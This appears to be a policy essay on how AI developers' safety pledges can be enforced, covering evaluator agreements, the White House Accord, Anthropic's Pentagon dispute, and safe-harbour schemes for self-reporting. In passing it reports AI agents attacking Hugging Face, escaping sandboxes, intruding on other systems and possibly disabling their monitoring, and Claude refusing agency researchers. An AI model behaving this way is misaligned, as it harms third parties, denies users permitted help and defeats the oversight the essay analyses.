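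He also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with an outside safety partner. All three thought the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week he watched outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three have reason to be angry, but the published terms support their main complaint.

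OpenAI argues in its defence that nobody has yet standardised how embedded evaluators should work, and that it has to protect security and confidentiality. Both points are reasonable. An outsider with an employee's access to model weights is a security risk, and a six-week trial is a sensible way to find out what goes wrong. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the trial with a broader assessment in early 2027, which would also cover how the company uses test results to decide on releases, but they haven't settled the details.

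If the evaluators find something bad, they can put pressure on OpenAI mainly by publicising it, but OpenAI has some control over what they publish. The company may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report would omit even the most dangerous behaviour it found in one. The foundation's safety committee receives the full report, and in that case it would be the only body outside management in a position to act.

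The evaluators did win the right to describe these limits. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to be generous, since a list of refusals would look bad. But the agreements are short, and OpenAI can still decline to renew them.

Anthropic's version of the pledge may be harder to abandon quietly, because it apparently also appears in the company's prospectus. Shareholders could sue if it was false when made.

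### The White House Accord

The newest set of voluntary promises covers the whole American industry but fits on one page. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* lists what each company undertook to do:

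1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways;
2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. give an independent committee of the board the job of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

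If the first promise is read literally, a company breaks it whenever one of its models enters a system it shouldn't, which had happened at most of these companies before they signed. OpenAI already had an internal safety group and a board committee, so the accord added only the external audit. SpaceXAI has to do more to comply, if the AI Safety Index was right that the company had no meaningful safety team.

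Nobody outside the companies has a formal role in enforcing the accord. Each company picks its own auditor, and the four promises don't require it to publish what the auditor finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no penalty for a signatory that backs out.

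The accord could still have legal effects its signatories didn't intend. Its opening lines commit the companies to developing AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". The FTC has to show that a deceptive claim mattered to consumers, and it could cite this line as strong evidence that the companies meant customers to rely on their promises. The companies would reply that they were making a political declaration at the White House. The FTC's chair attended the meeting, so he may be reluctant to bring the case.

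OpenAI has since presented its November agreements with evaluators as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The link is odd because the accord demands only an independent assessment, and Altman had promised employee-level access 17 days earlier. On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027 (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). No auditor's report under the accord appears to be public yet.

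### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried policing themselves after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of codes on pollution and safety that its members had to adopt. For its first decade or so the programme relied mostly on peer pressure and self-reporting.

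Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed roughly 3,600 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the toxic emissions each plant reported to the US government by how poisonous each chemical was, then compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same line of business. Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than companies that had never joined.

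The companies that joined also tended to be dirtier than their peers already. That should have left them more room for easy improvements, which makes their slow progress look worse. But companies that expected to have trouble cutting emissions may have joined for the good publicity, in which case membership didn't cause their slow progress. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study of 2,963 plants, and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The association has since made members obtain outside certification.

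American nuclear operators did better. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades each plant about every two years, using teams that include experienced staff from other plants. Chief executives learn one another's grades at an annual meeting, where a bad grade is humiliating, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. Federal regulators were tightening their own rules in the same years, so not all of the improvement can be credited to the institute.

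The institute also needed those regulators. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner had not fixed the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's top executives left.

Nuclear operators faced inspectors who knew what to look for, financial penalties, embarrassment, and a regulator that could shut them down. They also risked losing their insurance if they left the scheme. Responsible Care in the 1990s had almost none of these pressures. The White House Accord falls between the two because it provides for outside checks but sets no consequences for failing them.

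The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that one more accident anywhere could finish the whole industry. Anthropic gave investors a similar warning about AI. But most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so they could show everything to an engineer from another company without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so inspectors from a rival developer would be unacceptable, and neutral evaluators are probably the best substitute. The institute also kept its reports confidential, which helped operators to be frank with it. AI companies could reasonably ask for the same, but only if a body with real power over them read the reports.

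### Testing one pledge

A promise that "outside evaluators will see every model before release" has several loopholes. "See" could mean having the model for months or for an afternoon. "Every model" may or may not include an upgrade such as Google's Deep Think. "Release" may not include a preview, which Google once argued wasn't yet a full release. A developer could also keep the promise and still have an accident like OpenAI's, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model. The promise would be better if it applied before large-scale internal use, named the evaluators and guaranteed them a minimum number of weeks with the model.

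OpenAI's November agreements fall short of this pledge. METR will study a single training run, and Transluce will see a handful of models. OpenAI could release a new model in the meantime without showing it to any of the other parties or breaking the agreements.

The easiest improvement would be to let evaluators publish the name of each model they tested and when they tested it. Anyone could then compare that list with the developer's releases. In the invented example earlier, the developer had a 0.3 chance of exposure, so honesty was more profitable only if exposure would lose it more than $4 billion. If a public list made exposure certain, any loss above the $1.2 billion it stood to gain from dishonesty would be enough.

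Somebody still has to impose that loss, and who can do so depends on where the developer puts the pledge.

| Where the developer makes the pledge | Who could notice a breach | Who could act on it | How the developer could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its website | Anyone, if evaluators publish what they tested | Customers and the press; consumer authorities if the claim misleads | Edit the page |
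| A contract with an evaluator | The evaluator | The evaluator, by protesting or suing | Let the contract expire |
| OpenAI's board rules | The safety committee | The committee, by halting the release | Change the rules; OpenAI must warn California before weakening the committee |
| Anthropic's board rules | Directors, and trustees if told | The trustees, by replacing directors | Change the rules |
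| The White House Accord | An auditor the company chose | A committee of the company's board | Withdraw |
| Its legal framework under California's SB 53 | Watchdogs and whistleblowers | The attorney general, for up to $1 million per violation | Amend it and publish a reason |
| An agreement with an attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general, in court | Only with the attorney general's consent |
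| A contract with a large customer | The customer, from the evaluators' list | The customer, by leaving or withholding payment | Wait for the contract to end |

An agreement with an attorney general is the hardest of these to escape, but a state can get one only when it has something the company wants. OpenAI, for example, needed two states not to oppose its restructuring. Most developers will never need anything similar from a state, although a state that sues a developer could demand the pledge as a condition of settling.

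A customer contract is the most practical choice for everyone else. Anthropic's five largest customers each pay it about $4 billion a year, on average. If one of them had a clause letting it cancel the day Anthropic released a model that no evaluator had seen, Anthropic would risk losing more than three times the $1.2 billion in the example, though it would have spent some of that revenue on computing. No regulator would have to act, and Anthropic couldn't remove the clause without the customer's agreement.

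## Can a developer be penalised for keeping its promises or admitting its failures?

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause training, and no fine, lawsuit or visible loss of customers followed. The same week, it kept another safety commitment by refusing to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the government banned it as a supplier. A rival could reasonably conclude that keeping a promise may bring a heavier penalty than withdrawing one. Developers that admit failures take a related risk, because critics and prosecutors can use what they publish against them.

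### Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, on terms that always prohibited those two uses. The limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model, as Judge Rita Lin explains in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At first the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

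That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), gave the company three days to accept his demand. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

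Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk on 3 March, relying on a memo by a senior official, Emil Michael, who called the company hostile. Michael emailed Amodei the next morning about their draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

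### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts on 9 March. It won in California, where Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not apply to Anthropic. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

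On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm.

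Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin had considered what appear to be the same two episodes and gave them little weight. In the first, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. In the second, an unnamed executive had asked questions about an operation, and Amodei assured the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not let the government blacklist a supplier for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation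 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the exclusion followed from the company's refusal of a contract term, not from its advocacy. The second account is more discouraging for other developers, because if refusing a contract term is enough, keeping quiet would not protect a company, and it could avoid exclusion only by giving up the restriction.

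On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request appears to be public. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, including as a subcontractor, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider ban.

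### What did keeping the restrictions cost?

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm after the announcements, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Nolan reports that the company warned in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

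But Anthropic's sales reached $11.6 billion in the April–June quarter, up from $787 million a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Lin had suspended the measures before her in late March, so these figures can't show what the full ban would have cost. They do suggest that a company growing this fast can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might have had to give in.

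The government's supporters see an ordinary dispute between a buyer and a supplier. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a supplier that can withhold or limit important technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else, but a much weaker reason to forbid an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its unrelated civilian business, as Hegseth's announcement did.

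National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Any developer that wants military customers therefore has a reason not to promise restrictions.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth set his deadline. Nothing suggests the two events were connected, but they make a useful comparison.

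In the 2023 version, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for them. Semafor reported in February that under version 3, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The promise used to depend only on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, but now it also depends on how good its competitors' models are. The leading developers overtake one another so often that Anthropic could nearly always say its lead was too small.

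Anthropic mainly blamed competition. But Holden Karnofsky complained that the old rules put pressure on the company to conclude that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, and that complaint applies to any strict pledge. Such pressure can make test results less trustworthy, particularly when the company judges its own results.

Critics had expected the pledge to fail. In July 2024, in a passage Gallagher quotes, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns, so even a company founded for safety would have to act like any other business.

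Hermle and Leicht were right about the outcome. Their explanation is harder to confirm because Anthropic blamed its rivals, not its investors, though pressure from one is closely related to pressure from the other. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use its AI to build better AI, and it told investors it would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. It can't easily promise the same investors that it will stop building better AI.

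Anthropic's defence is partly reasonable. If it had paused alone, less careful developers might have taken its customers and left the public no safer. But it already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and it got credit for the pledge for more than two years before deciding that competition made it unworkable. Gallagher concludes that the policy failed because it "applied to Anthropic alone", which is an argument for binding every developer to the same rule.

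Withdrawing the pledge has had little measurable effect. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index called such changes "moving the goalposts", Axios reports, but still ranked Anthropic first. Anthropic also gained business customers that spring, perhaps partly because it stood up to the Pentagon, so keeping its restrictions on military use may have helped the company as well as hurt it.

### Whose evidence do the complaints use?

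Outsiders rely mostly on what developers publish, so a company that runs more tests and reports more of the results gives its critics more to use against it. The table shows where the evidence came from in six of the main disputes of 2026.

| Who complained, and about what | Main evidence | Did the developer supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project: OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's system card | Yes |
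| The Midas Project: no risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra | Sections missing from the system card | No; the complaint is about an omission |
| Florida: ChatGPT's safety claims | Advertisements, a former executive's email, researchers posing as teenagers | Mostly not |
| California: OpenAI's unsafe testing | Hugging Face's discovery, OpenAI's reports and its answers to investigators | Much of it, some under investigation |
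| LASST, a nonprofit: the Hugging Face hack | Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's admission, outside reports | Partly |
| America First Policy Institute: against Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit | Anthropic's public warnings about AI, among other arguments | Partly |

The first case is the clearest example of a company suffering for its candour. OpenAI admitted in the system card that its internal monitoring had gaps. Without that admission, the Midas Project, as an outsider, would have had no way to show that the gaps existed.

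However, where the law requires a report, a developer now takes a risk by leaving out its failures. OpenAI could not safely have left out its admission, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the complaint about Astra shows that watchdogs notice omissions too.

Florida needed much less information from OpenAI, because millions of people use ChatGPT and anyone can test it. But outsiders cannot see an agent escape from a developer's sandbox unless it attacks them. Developers are therefore penalised most for candour about catastrophic risks, where the public has the fewest other sources of information.

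Anthropic's opponents have also used its general warnings about AI against it. In November the think tank supporting the Pentagon cited the company's statements about the threat that frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). A developer that had said less about the dangers would have given its opponents less to cite. Anthropic told investors that its positions on safety could bring "political backlash".

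Still, admitting a failure doesn't reliably lead to a lawsuit. No state appears to have sued Anthropic, Google or Meta over the intrusions they disclosed, and part of California's complaint against OpenAI is that it disclosed too little. The OpenAI case also involved an angry attorney general, a well-known victim and about 700 agents, and any of these may have contributed more to the lawsuit than the company's admission.

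The stronger incentive may be to avoid looking for failures, a temptation DuPont also faced. A developer that kept poor logs would have no count of incidents to give California, so it might appear safer than OpenAI.

### How large a discount does honesty need?

Governments could respond by making developers report failures, by punishing those that report their own failures less severely, or by protecting them from some penalties altogether, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. The arithmetic is a small extension of the deterrence condition. A developer that has discovered its own lapse does better by reporting it when

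R < q × L

Here R is the developer's loss if it reports the lapse, q is the chance that someone else exposes the lapse if the developer does not report it, and L is the developer's loss if that happens.

In the invented example, L was $4 billion and the chance of exposure was 0.3, so silence costs $1.2 billion on average. Reporting makes financial sense only if it costs less than that, which requires a discount of more than 70% on L. If the chance of exposure is 0.1, the discount has to exceed 90%. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) showed that such discounts need not weaken deterrence. A company deciding whether to skip a test still faces almost the same expected loss, but it now pays that loss with certainty.

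If reporting were compulsory but earned no discount, then with the same numbers, a company caught hiding its lapse would have to lose a further $9.3 billion for reporting to be cheaper. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Compulsory reporting would still help, because many companies obey clear laws even when they could profit by breaking them, and because honest developers would no longer be the only ones with incidents on record.

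No single authority can reduce all the penalties a developer might face for admitting a failure. California could waive its own, but OpenAI would still have to worry about eight other states, Florida, the FTC, the EU, private plaintiffs and its customers. Congress could bind the states, but not the EU or the customers.

### What happened in aviation?

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a good way to warn TWA's pilots.

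The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the following year, but pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 it handed the job to NASA, which removes names from the reports and cannot punish anyone. A pilot who reports within ten days can escape a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots who have broken the rules in the previous five years. NASA has received about two million reports.

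Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it passed a law that made aviation reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. Danish air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and in the first year of the new system they filed more than 900. Their mistakes are very unlikely to have increased 60-fold, so the figures show that people report more when they feel safe. The figures don't measure how many accidents the reports prevented.

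These schemes mainly protect individuals, so the closest equivalent for AI would protect an engineer who reports an escaped agent, not the company that built it. Pilots also have a better reason to be careful than the threat of a penalty, because a crash could kill them.

### Do safe harbours shield neglect?

A company can abuse leniency. The FAA runs a separate programme that waives fines for airlines that disclose and correct their own violations. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure even though the airline kept flying the planes for days, and some of them turned out to have cracks. Two FAA inspectors complained, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

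Companies may also report only trivial violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for self-reported violations since the 1990s. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, 2004) compared those cases with ones the agency had discovered itself, and found that the self-reported cases more often concerned paperwork and less often pollution. A developer might likewise report a late system card while keeping quiet about an agent that had disabled its monitoring.

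US Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would go beyond reducing fines. It would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers publish a model card and the model's specification. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. The bill, which does not appear to have become law, would reward disclosure directly. But if a developer was careless without being reckless and disclosed everything the bill requires, an injured patient could be unable to sue it.

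A narrower bargain could follow the environmental agency's rules. A company generally has to report a violation within 21 days of discovering it, before anyone else finds it, and then fix it. The agency excludes cases of serious harm and, most importantly for deterrence, can still take back whatever the company gained by breaking the rules. Under similar terms, a developer that made $1.2 billion by skipping its tests could avoid further punishment by confessing, but it would have to give up the money.

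Under conditions like these, OpenAI would get no credit for the Hugging Face attack, because the victim found it first. It would get none for GPT-5.3-Codex either, because it noticed the possible shortfall and released the model anyway. Anthropic might qualify for the intrusions it disclosed in July, depending on when it discovered them. Developers with near misses, such as an agent that escaped its sandbox but did no damage, would be most likely to benefit. Other developers could learn from their reports before the same weakness caused harm, as TWA's pilots could have learned from United's.
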